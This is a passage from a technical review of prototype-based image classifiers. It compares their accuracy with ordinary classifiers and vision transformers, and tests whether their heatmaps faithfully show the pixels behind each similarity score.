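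People may not have a single notion of similarity for a network to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from psychology that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that A may seem more like B than B seems like A. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry. But the paper also cites a finding that distances can match human judgements very well if each dimension is weighted to suit the context. Identifying birds is a fairly specific context, so a network might need to agree with people only about the features that matter for that task.

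### What would settle the question

Elhadri and colleagues still describe the gap between the network's similarity and human similarity as unresolved, and call for human-aligned measures. Researchers could measure this gap by showing people pairs of patches and asking how similar they look, without revealing the network's scores or labels. *PiPS* (2026), which explains models that label every pixel of an image, already asks participants to rate the similarity between a prototype and the input from 1 to 5.

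A fair test should include pairs from the whole range of scores. If people saw only the matches that the network displays, the study could find high-scoring pairs that don't look alike, but it would miss similar-looking pairs that score low. The photographs should include ordinary variations such as compression and lighting, and the raters should know the subject as well as the intended users do. The level of agreement among raters would set a realistic target for the network.

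Ratings alone would not show whether the network and the raters relied on the same features. To test this, researchers could alter one feature at a time, as Nauta and colleagues do, and ask people to predict which change will lower the similarity score most. If people predicted correctly for most prototypes, including on photographs from a new source, the sceptics' objection would be much weaker. If they rated the pairs much as the network did but could not predict the effect of the changes, the agreement would probably depend on features that happen to occur together in the dataset.

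## The accuracy cost and the move to vision transformers

Even a user who trusts the displayed similarities may reject a prototype network if it makes more mistakes than a black box would. Researchers can compare the network with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone to see how much the prototypes reduce accuracy. A hospital choosing a system needs to compare it with the most accurate classifier available, whatever its design. Rudin's rule against unnecessary black boxes also depends on this comparison.

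### The same backbone with and without prototypes

Chen and colleagues made the first comparison for six backbones. They trained the ordinary classifiers on the same cropped bird photographs as the ProtoPNets and averaged three runs of each:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
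| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

On average, the ProtoPNets were 0.8 points less accurate than the ordinary classifiers. Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest classifiers and lowered that of the other four, so the ProtoPNets' accuracies vary less. The prototype layer may limit how much a good backbone can contribute, or the training settings may have suited some backbones better than others. On cars, the two kinds of network differed by at most 3 points.

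The test set has 5,794 photographs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A difference of 0.3 points could therefore be due to the choice of test photographs, but the losses of about 3 points on the ResNets are too large to explain that way.

### The best classifier of any design

The second gap was much wider. The most accurate network that Chen and colleagues listed was MA-CNN, which attends to parts of the bird but has no prototypes. On full photographs, it reached 86.5%, while single ProtoPNets reached 72.7% to 75.7%, so even the best of them was almost 11 points behind.

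Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets narrowed the accuracy gap. One such ensemble reached 80.8% accuracy on full photographs, and another reached 84.8% on cropped ones. The second figure is close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, an unconstrained network that also used the birds' bounding boxes.

Unconstrained classifiers then improved to almost 90% by 2020. AMP, the design with prototypes at right angles, comes close at 88.4%, although it used cropped images and a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist. The present gap may be larger, since the 2020 figure is six years old.

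### Why published figures are hard to compare

Cropping alone can change accuracy more than most new designs do. With the same backbones, Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNets scored 4.4 to 5.8 points higher on cropped bird photographs than on full ones. Cropping removes much of the background and makes the bird larger, but a person or a program has to find the bird first.

Comparing an ensemble of three ProtoPNets with a single B-CNN also favours the ProtoPNets, because ordinary classifiers usually improve when combined too. The ensemble reached 84.8% accuracy, while its best member reached 80.2% alone.

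Pretraining on iNaturalist prepares a network better for identifying birds than pretraining on ImageNet does. When a new prototype design uses iNaturalist and the older design it is compared with used ImageNet, readers can easily mistake the benefit of the pretraining for a benefit of the new design.

Researchers also differ in how they choose the model to report. CUB has no standard validation set, and many teams do not set aside training images to make one. If they try many settings and report the one that did best on the test photographs, some of its accuracy is due to luck. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, measured the effect by selecting models on a validation set and then on the test set. With the original kind of prototype, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the backbone.

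### From a convolutional grid to tokens

Much of the improvement since ProtoPNet has come from better backbones, including vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a vector called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 16 pixels wide, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens, compared with 49 latent patches in ProtoPNet. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the whole image, and an ordinary vision transformer uses it to predict the label.

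In a transformer layer, each token uses attention to take in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, including distant ones. If the token on a bird's beak gives the tail a weight of 0.3, roughly 30% of its mixture comes from the tail. Information can therefore cross the image in one layer, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads gradually from neighbouring positions. This makes a token's position in the grid weaker evidence of what its vector describes.

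Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, tested what happens when older prototype designs use transformers as backbones. They tuned the settings of every design and averaged six runs on full photographs. DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and CaiT-XXS-24 are three fairly small transformers pretrained on ImageNet:

| Accuracy on birds | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S | CaiT-XXS-24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 80.57% | 84.28% | 83.95% |
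| ProtoPNet | 81.36% | 84.04% | 84.02% |
| TesNet | 77.72% | 81.36% | 81.52% |
| ProtoTree | 68.50% | 70.57% | 72.33% |
| ProtoPFormer | 82.26% | 84.85% | 84.79% |

With DeiT-S, ProtoPNet reached 84.04%, more than 8 points above the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs, although its prototypes worked in much the same way. Xue and colleagues' claim that transformers degrade ProtoPNet's performance holds for dogs and cars with the two larger transformers, where ProtoPNet scored between 1 and 2.2 points below the ordinary transformer, but on birds the two scored about the same. ProtoTree lost between 11 and 14 points on birds, so the loss in accuracy depends heavily on how a design uses its prototypes.

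Besides the accuracy problem, ProtoPNet's prototypes often responded to the background when the model used a transformer, and their heatmaps were scattered across the image. Xue and colleagues call this "prototype distraction". In one of their examples, two prototypes that were supposed to identify a red-winged blackbird matched the bird's surroundings.

### ProtoPFormer's global and local prototypes

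Xue and colleagues' ProtoPFormer has two kinds of prototypes. It compares global prototypes with the class token and local ones with the tokens of individual squares. Each kind produces its own class scores, and the network combines them in a weighted sum with fixed weights. In one image of an indigo bunting, the global prototypes slightly favoured the boat-tailed grackle, but the local ones matched the bunting's head, belly and feet and corrected the mistake.

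The network also uses the class token to find the bird. It estimates how much each square contributed to the class token by multiplying together the attention weights of successive layers:

R(l) = (I + average attention in layer l) × R(l − 1)

R starts as the identity matrix, I. Adding I at each layer accounts for the information a token carries forward unchanged. For birds, the network keeps the 81 squares with the greatest influence on the class token and ignores the other 115. This should remove most of the background, unless the class token relies on the background.

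A further penalty makes the local prototypes more specific. The program treats each heatmap as a bell-shaped spot with a centre and a spread. It penalizes spots that are too wide, and pairs of prototypes in the same class whose centres are too close:

penalty for two centres = max(2 − squared distance, 0)

Centres at (3, 3) and (3, 4) have a penalty of 1, and centres at (3, 3) and (5, 3) have none. The penalty keeps prototypes apart on the image, though two could still lie on different parts of the same wing.

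ProtoPFormer beat the ordinary transformer in all nine combinations of backbone and dataset, by an average of 1.1 points. On birds, however, it used 20 prototypes per species, ten global and ten local, twice as many as ProtoPNet. When Xue and colleagues reduced the global prototypes to three per species, accuracy fell to 80.31% with DeiT-Ti and 83.40% with DeiT-S, slightly below the ordinary transformers. Global prototypes are also harder to interpret, because the class token does not correspond to any region of the image.

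ProtoPFormer also omits projection. Xue and colleagues found that projection lowered accuracy on transformers, and they prefer to treat prototypes as abstractions from the whole training set. So some of the network's accuracy comes from dropping a constraint that was meant to make ProtoPNet interpretable.

### ProtoViT's prototypes of several patches

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) object to omitting projection. They argue that without it, the training patch closest to a prototype can be arbitrarily far from it, so showing that patch does not explain the decision. They suspect that projection lowered ProtoPFormer's accuracy because its prototypes did not lie close enough to any real patch. Their network, ProtoViT, trains its prototypes to lie near real tokens before projecting them.

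Each ProtoViT prototype has up to four sub-prototypes, each matching one token. Four tokens of a 14 by 14 grid cover the same area as one position in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid. The tokens need not form a square, so a prototype can follow a curved neck or a thin leg. ProtoViT compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is at most 1.

A greedy procedure chooses the matches. It finds the most similar pair of sub-prototype and token, sets both aside, and repeats the search with those that remain. Suppose a prototype has only two sub-prototypes, and the image has two tokens:

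| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-prototype A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sub-prototype B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The procedure first matches A with token 1, which leaves token 2 for B, and the total is 1.20. Matching A with token 2 and B with token 1 would have given 1.65. Greedy matching is simple and never uses a token twice, but it doesn't always find the best overall match.

After each match, the next token must lie within one position of the last one. Without this rule, ProtoViT matched one part of a least tern prototype to the bird's beak and other parts to its feet, which look similarly thin at that scale. Another penalty encourages the sub-prototypes of one prototype to resemble each other. Training can also switch off sub-prototypes that do not fit, and the score makes up for the missing ones:

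score = (4 / number kept) × sum of the cosine similarities of those kept

If three sub-prototypes remain, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 4/3 × 2.4 = 3.2 out of a possible 4.

With DeiT-S, ProtoViT reached 85.37% accuracy on birds. When Ma and colleagues removed both the rule about neighbouring tokens and the penalty for dissimilar sub-prototypes, accuracy rose only to 85.54%. Removing the class token, which carries information about the whole image, had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 84.12%. ProtoViT subtracts this token from every other token before comparing them, which is meant to bring out what is distinctive about each square of the image.

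ProtoViT's best accuracy on birds was 85.82%, with CaiT as the backbone. Ma and colleagues write that it outperforms the black-box transformers used as backbones, and they list 83.95% for the ordinary CaiT. But they took that figure from Xue and colleagues, who used full photographs, whereas ProtoViT used cropped ones. The difference is 1.9 points, and cropping raised the accuracy of the early ProtoPNets by more than twice that. Transformers may benefit less from cropping, but the comparison cannot show that prototypes improved the backbone.

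Good accuracy also does not show that the prototypes mean what they seem to. Baniecki and Biecek used prototypes taken from photographs of cars in a ProtoViT that classifies birds, and the model still reached about 85% accuracy.

### Prototypes on frozen backbones

ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adjust the backbone during training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prototypes from the effect of changing the backbone. A frozen backbone removes this difficulty because every classifier receives the same vectors. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) compared classifiers on a frozen backbone, using images of the digestive tract and a transformer pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

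They grouped the tokens of each class into clusters and used between 5 and 15 cluster centres per class as prototypes. The similarity of a token to a prototype depends on its distance from all the prototypes:

similarity = 1 − (distance to this prototype / sum of distances to all prototypes)

A token at distances of 1, 3 and 4 from three prototypes has similarities of 0.875, 0.625 and 0.5. The method rescales these numbers, converts them to "low", "medium" or "high", and uses rules to label each token as normal or abnormal tissue. It classifies the image as abnormal if at least half of its 196 tokens are labeled abnormal.

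Vasilakakis and Iakovidis measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random abnormal image a higher score than a random normal one. With a backbone trained on endoscopy images, the prototypes' AUC was within a few hundredths of that of the best classifiers on the same features, and on one dataset it was about 0.99. The gap was wider with a backbone trained on ImageNet. Prototypes may therefore lose less accuracy when the backbone already separates the classes well, since a few cluster centres can then represent each class. However, distinguishing two classes of tissue is a much easier test than distinguishing 200 species of birds.

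On ImageNet, a larger problem with 1,000 classes, Geirhos and colleagues found that a vote among nearest neighbours was 2.7 points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same frozen DINOv2 features. This gives some idea of the accuracy cost, but it does not show how a small set of part-prototypes would do, because the vote drew on every training image.

One can also leave the whole classifier unchanged and look for prototypes inside it. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis describe earlier work that breaks down the last layer of a trained classifier into part-prototypes while preserving its accuracy. But the classifier was not trained to organise its features around parts that people recognise, so the prototypes might describe the last layer faithfully and still be hard to understand.

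### Retraining ProtoPNet with more tuning

Willard and colleagues suspected that many newer designs owed their higher accuracy to better settings. Prototype networks have unusually many settings, including the strength of each penalty and the number of prototypes. To test this, the researchers built ProtoPNeXt, a common framework for training different versions of ProtoPNet. Each version got the same three days on four graphics processors for every backbone. The program used earlier results to predict which settings were worth trying next, and tested them on a tenth of the training photographs.

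ProtoPNeXt improved accuracy on all six backbones by comparing vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance. The first settings it tried with cosine similarity beat the best network that used distance. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 but a squared distance of 4. TesNet and several other successors to ProtoPNet had also switched to cosine similarity, along with making other changes, so the switch may account for some of their improvement.

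The following results are for full photographs. The column headings for VGG and DenseNet seem to have changed places in the paper's main table, judging by its other tables, and the rows here correct this:

| Backbone | Ordinary classifier | Earlier ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on validation images | ProtoPNeXt, chosen on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
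| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Excluding ResNet-50, the earlier ProtoPNets were on average 2.3 points less accurate than the ordinary classifiers, and the retrained ones chosen on validation images were 0.5 points more accurate. ResNet-50 is a separate case because ProtoPNeXt used a version pretrained on iNaturalist, and the 78.7% for the ordinary classifier looks low for such a backbone. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on showing neighbours from several classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 with this kind of pretraining reached 85.83%, about the same as ProtoPNeXt.

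Willard and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that cosine similarity and careful tuning are enough for state-of-the-art accuracy among prototype networks. Their networks beat the published results of Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of several movable pieces, on two of the six backbones, and only when they used the test images to choose the networks. When they chose more fairly, without using the test images, their networks tied on ResNet-50 and were less accurate on the other five. But when they trained movable prototypes under the same budget, these performed about as well as ordinary ones, which supports their suspicion about tuning.

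### A price of interpretability or weak tuning

Elhadri and colleagues argue that part-prototype models have uncompetitive accuracy partly because they are less expressive, since they decide from a fixed number of local features of fixed size. An ordinary classifier can use anything in the backbone's output, so it has more ways to separate two similar sparrows. If they are right, a model must lose some accuracy to give explanations that people can follow. ProtoPFormer's results fit this view, since its accuracy fell with fewer global prototypes and with projection.

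The same survey also supports the other explanation. Elhadri and colleagues note that these models train in several stages, need careful tuning and can be less stable than black-box models. Chen and colleagues had already suggested in the ProtoPNet paper that more extensive training might reduce the accuracy gap, and the ProtoPNeXt experiments showed that it could.

Willard and colleagues also tested the supposed trade-off between accuracy and prototype quality more directly. They repeated the search for settings, this time maximizing accuracy multiplied by a score for prototype quality. Across six comparisons, the prototype score rose every time, while accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, with an average loss of 0.2. One of the resulting networks identified 86.2% of the birds with only 253 prototypes, little more than one per species. A network with few prototypes can therefore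 be accurate, at least when its backbone has been pretrained on many photographs of wildlife.

Weak tuning is the better explanation for the accuracy gap between prototype networks and ordinary classifiers on the same backbone. Which kind is more accurate depends on the backbone, and the gap shrinks with more careful training, which would be surprising if prototypes lowered accuracy by a fixed amount. However, Willard and colleagues ran their tuning search only on prototype networks. Ordinary classifiers might also have improved with three days of tuning on four processors, and prototype networks could then again be slightly less accurate. A fair test would give both kinds the same search, pretraining and photographs, and would choose the final networks without using the test set.

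The gap to the best unconstrained classifier is harder to explain. Part of it may come from resolution, since most prototype networks still use backbones pretrained on images of 224 by 224 pixels. They could adopt larger images without changing how they classify. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a prototype network today has to accept more mistakes. ProtoPNeXt reaches 86.4% accuracy, while unconstrained classifiers had almost reached 90% by 2020, so it makes about a third more mistakes than they did. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the explanations help people catch them.

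## Does the heatmap show what the network compared?

An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if it directs them to the right part of the photograph. When ProtoPNet puts boxes around two birds' heads and gives their similarity as 6.5, a user will conclude that this score, multiplied by its weight, helped to decide the species, and that the score came from the pixels inside the boxes. The first conclusion is true by construction. The second relies on a display program outside the network, which enlarges the activation map on the assumption that each position in the grid describes the corresponding place in the photograph.

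### The pixels behind one square

The enlarged map gives each of its 49 positions a square 32 pixels wide, or about 2% of the image. But VGG-16's receptive field is 212 pixels wide, so the latent patch in the middle of the grid can depend on 90% of the image. Much of a corner patch's receptive field falls outside the image, but the patch can still depend on 122 by 122 pixels, more than 14 times the area of its square. On average, a patch can depend on 52.5% of the image.

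*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* calls this average the mean receptive field and reports that it is 100% for most backbones in earlier work on part-prototypes, so every latent patch in those networks can depend on every pixel. The paper gives VGG-19's 70% as the lowest value, but its table lists 52.5% for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used.

A large receptive field doesn't prove that the box is in the wrong place, because the pixels near the field's centre usually have the most influence. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, and *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a tiny network. It has two convolutional layers, and each filter copies the value diagonally up and to the left of its centre. The input is a 3 by 3 grid of pixels, all zero except for a 1 in the top left corner. The first layer moves the 1 to the middle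 of the grid. The second shrinks the grid to 2 by 2, with the 1 in the bottom right corner. Enlarging this output to the size of the input would highlight the bottom right, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

The example shows that enlarging the map does not work correctly for all convolutional networks. It does not show how often real heatmaps are wrong, and nobody would train such a network on purpose. The heatmap's smooth colours also make it look as though the network scored every pixel, when it computed only 49 scores.

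### Changing the pixels outside the box

If a prototype's score depended only on pixels inside the box shown to the user, changing the rest of the photograph would not affect it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They call a score's dependence on pixels outside the box "spatial misalignment."

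For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its heatmap, a more generous threshold than ProtoPNet's usual 5%. They then searched, over 40 small steps, for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. They compared the original and altered photographs with these measures, each averaged over the test set:

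location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new boxes / area covered by either box)

activation change = (old score − new score) / old score

rank change = new rank − old rank, where the rank is the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher

If a 60-by-60-pixel box moves 20 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 2,400 of the 4,800 pixels they cover together, so the location change is 50%. If the score falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25%. If five prototypes of other species overtake the original one, the rank change is 5. A fourth measure is the loss of accuracy.

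Sacha and colleagues tested four designs with ResNet-34, before and after a repair described below:

| Design | Location change | Activation change | Rank change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 |
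| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 |

The changes also lowered the unrepaired ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2% and ProtoTree's from 82.5% to 70.4%, although they left the region presented as the evidence untouched. With VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation changed by only 7.0%, as one would expect if the receptive field were part of the cause.

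The search looks for the most harmful changes, so it shows that outside pixels can alter a score, but not how much they contribute to it in an ordinary photograph. Comparing activation changes between designs can also mislead, because ProtoPNet's logarithm can make the score of a close match fall by a quarter when the latent patch has hardly moved. Sacha and colleagues suspect TesNet did well because of its similarity function, since removing its special training penalties made little difference.

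Their repair has two parts. One is a penalty during training. The program passes each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalizes differences between the two activation maps:

alignment loss = ‖s − s̄‖, where s is the original map and s̄ is the map of the masked image

The other part alters random rectangles in half of the training images, either replacing them with grey or noise or adding noise to them. This adds almost no training time, whereas the alignment loss makes training about 40% longer. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the activation change to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding a strong alignment loss reduced the activation change to 1.7% but brought accuracy back down to 76.5%.

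The repair works well for ProtoPNet, without reducing accuracy, but hardly at all for ProtoPool. Sacha and colleagues relate this to ProtoPool's similarity score, which is already higher for compact matches. Yet ProtoPool's boxes moved more than any other design's, both before and after the repair. The repair also doesn't shrink the receptive field, so it reduces outside influence without ruling it out.

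### Deleting the pixels that the heatmap highlights

One can also test the display from the other side, by removing the pixels it marks as most important. If they produced the score, the score should collapse. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, blackened up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest. After each step, they computed

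similarity ratio = score after deletion / original score, both at the grid position that originally matched best

A ratio near 1 means the deleted pixels did not matter. The 2% limit keeps the altered images reasonably natural and happens to equal the area of one 32-pixel square.

They compared the usual enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the backbone. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the pixels layer by layer. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, adds a random map as a baseline. These are its average ratios for patches of test images, with ResNet-50 as the backbone:

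| Design and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the score by 5% on average, compared with 2% for random pixels. ProtoPNet's maps did much better on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the image, so even a badly placed map covers part of it. The ProtoPNets that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested were only 71% to 75% accurate, so better-trained ones might give different results. ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet all inherited ProtoPNet's code for drawing the boxes, and the researchers expect the same problem in them.

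A misplaced box can make a network look worse than it is. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images seemed to lie on the background. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) and 0.5% of the matching patches did. In one example, ProtoTree seemed from the enlarged map to be comparing only branches, but the bird also contributed to the match. Someone who pruned prototypes by looking at their boxes might have removed about a third of them by mistake.

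The 0.5% figure is only partly reassuring, however. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background only if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird, so a patch that was 90% foliage would not be counted. The figure also depends on PRP being accurate. PRP was the most faithful method in the table, but deleting the pixels it chose still left 61% to 71% of the score on average.

The deletion test also qualifies the claim that these networks compare whole images. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted pixels in PRP's order from the images behind the prototypes, the average score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels had been deleted for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, and at around 7% for ProtoTree. A match can therefore depend on a small share of the pixels even when the receptive field covers the whole image, and those pixels may be scattered or lie outside the box.

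### Tracing the score back through the network

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced PRP because enlarging the map ignores everything that happens inside the backbone. PRP starts from the similarity score and passes it backwards. Each unit in the network shares its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / total input of j) × relevance of j

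If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 4.5 and 1.5. Repeating this through every layer gives each pixel a share of the relevance.

One example uses photographs of horses, many of which carry a photographer's watermark. ProtoPNet's heatmap for one horse prototype covered the lower left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark, so a user could not tell which mattered. PRP put most of the relevance on the watermark. On a second photograph, ProtoPNet's heatmap spread across the whole image, while PRP again highlighted the watermark. ProtoPNet's heatmap can therefore hide a real confound as well as suggest a false one.

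PRP takes little computing time, about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrads with ten noisy copies. Its larger drawback is that it is a post-hoc explanation, which advocates of ProtoPNet wanted to avoid. PRP's designers chose the rules for sharing relevance, and the network doesn't use those rules to classify anything, so different rules would produce a different heatmap for the same score.

The evidence for PRP is also mixed. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* tested maps by starting with random noise and restoring the real pixels in order of importance, to see how soon the prototype's score recovered. With a shortened ResNet-18, recovery took 25.4% of the pixels in PRP's order and 96.8% in the enlarged map's order. With a shortened ResNet-50, PRP did slightly worse, needing all the pixels compared with 97.8% for the enlarged map.

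### Sharing the score fairly among pixels

Wolf and colleagues wanted a map that follows explicit rules. For example, a pixel that cannot affect the result should receive no credit, a pixel that does affect it should receive some, and the credits should add up to the quantity being explained. ProtoPNet's display breaks all three rules. Enlarging the map can highlight pixels that had no effect, cutting it off at the 95th percentile hides pixels that did, and the values do not add up to the prototype's distance.

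Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, satisfy all these rules. A pixel's value is its average effect on the result when one adds it to every possible selection of the other pixels:

ψᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (f(S with i) − f(S))

Here n is the number of pixels, S is a selection that excludes pixel i, and f is the network's output when a neutral value replaces every pixel outside the selection. Suppose an image has only two regions, a head and a tail, and the output is 0 with both hidden, 3 with only the head visible, 1 with only the tail visible and 6 with both visible. Adding the head raises the output by 3 when the tail is hidden and by 5 when it is visible, so the head's value is the average, 4. The tail's value is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The two values add up to 6, the output with both regions visible.

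The number of selections doubles with every added pixel, so nobody can calculate this exactly for a photograph. Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses the trained weights of a ProtoPNet to approximate the pixels' effects on each prototype's distance. They also drop ProtoPNet's logarithm, so that the class totals become weighted sums of distances, and they bound the values in the latent patches.

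ProtoPFaith takes about 90 minutes per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Its maps are also harder to read because they spread over most of the image, including much of the background, and leave no compact region to crop and label "head". Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image and that ProtoPNet's compact boxes are misleading. On chest X-rays, nearly all of ProtoPNet's prototype boxes lay in the background, where they would be no use to a doctor. ProtoPFaith's maps covered parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

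This is compatible with the finding that deleting a few per cent of the pixels destroys a match, because a score may depend on thousands of pixels and still collapse when the most important ones are deleted.

To compare the maps, Wolf and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance from the photographs behind the prototypes and measured how far the distance rose from zero. For birds, the score was 3.72 with ProtoPFaith's order and 0.0004 with ProtoPNet's. They report that ProtoPFaith scored more than 1,000 times higher in every experiment. This does not mean its maps are a thousand times more accurate, because a map with a separate value for every pixel can pick out scattered pixels that the network is unusually sensitive to, while an enlarged map like ProtoPNet's can only pick out neighbouring pixels in one smooth spot. The result is good evidence that ProtoPFaith finds influential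 pixels, but weaker evidence that a person would learn more from seeing them.

### Backbones with small receptive fields

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* changes the network instead of drawing a better map of one that mixes the whole image. Its design, PixPNet, cuts the backbone off at an earlier layer, before information has spread very far. VGG-13 up to its fourth pooling layer has a receptive field 76 pixels wide, and the mean receptive field is 9.69% of the image, about the size of a bird's head in many photographs. A prototype's score cannot depend on anything outside that receptive field.

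PixPNet also replaces the enlarged map. It calculates the exact receptive field of every latent patch and gives each pixel the highest score among the patches that the pixel could have influenced. A pixel in the receptive fields of two patches with scores of 2 and 5 gets 5. If the backbone's receptive field covered 100% of the image, the heatmap would be uniform, which would be uninformative but correct because every pixel could have influenced every patch.

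In the test that restores pixels to a noisy image, the new map was better than the enlarged one for every backbone. With the shortened VGG-13, the prototype's score recovered after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using the new map, compared with 84.1% using the enlarged one.

The smaller receptive field reduces accuracy on full photographs of birds:

| PixPNet's backbone | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
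| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13 to the fourth pooling layer | 9.69% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 to the fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 to the fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt to its third block | 100% | 81.8% |

The abstract's claim of better interpretability without a loss of accuracy is therefore overstated. The most accurate PixPNet has the same receptive field as the networks the paper criticises, and the one that clearly confines its prototypes to parts is 6.4 points less accurate, at 75.3%. Some of that gap may reflect the backbones, since ResNeXt is a stronger network than VGG-13. Still, 75.3% is about as good as the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs, so the original design could have had boxes that showed what the network compared, with little loss of accuracy. PixPNet also uses cosine distance and simply adds up each species'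 ten scores, so its accuracy does not depend on the receptive field alone.

### Attention between tokens

Truncating the backbone does not work for an ordinary vision transformer, because its first attention layer already mixes tokens from across the whole image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* lists ProtoPFormer with a mean receptive field of 100%. The finer grid makes the heatmap look more precise than it is.

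The mixture also changes from one photograph to the next. A convolutional network has a fixed receptive field, which one can calculate before seeing any image. In a transformer, the token on the beak might take in a lot of information from the tail in one photograph and almost none in another. Multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, as ProtoPFormer does to find the bird, estimates where a token's information came from, but doesn't show whether that information affected the match with a prototype.

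Restricting which tokens may match does not solve this either. ProtoPFormer ignores the squares that seem to be background, but it chooses them using attention weights from layers that have mixed the tokens. ProtoViT requires the tokens matched by one prototype to be neighbours, which keeps the picture compact without limiting what each token contains. However, tokens carry their own information forward from layer to layer, so a token on the beak may still describe mostly the beak.

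Experiments would have to measure how much it describes other parts. The test by Sacha and colleagues would suit transformers, because it requires only a box, a score and a way to calculate how the score responds to each pixel. But Sacha, Xu-Darme, Wolf and their colleagues all used convolutional backbones, so their results do not show how misleading the boxes of ProtoPFormer or ProtoViT are.

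## Can prototype explanations be manipulated?

Sacha and colleagues changed the pixels outside a prototype's box to measure how much those pixels mattered. An attacker could make similar changes to deceive whoever reads the explanation. What an attacker can do depends on their access. A patient who uploads a photograph to a diagnostic system controls only the input, whereas a supplier who delivers a trained network could also have replaced its prototypes or interfered with its training.

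### Altered inputs

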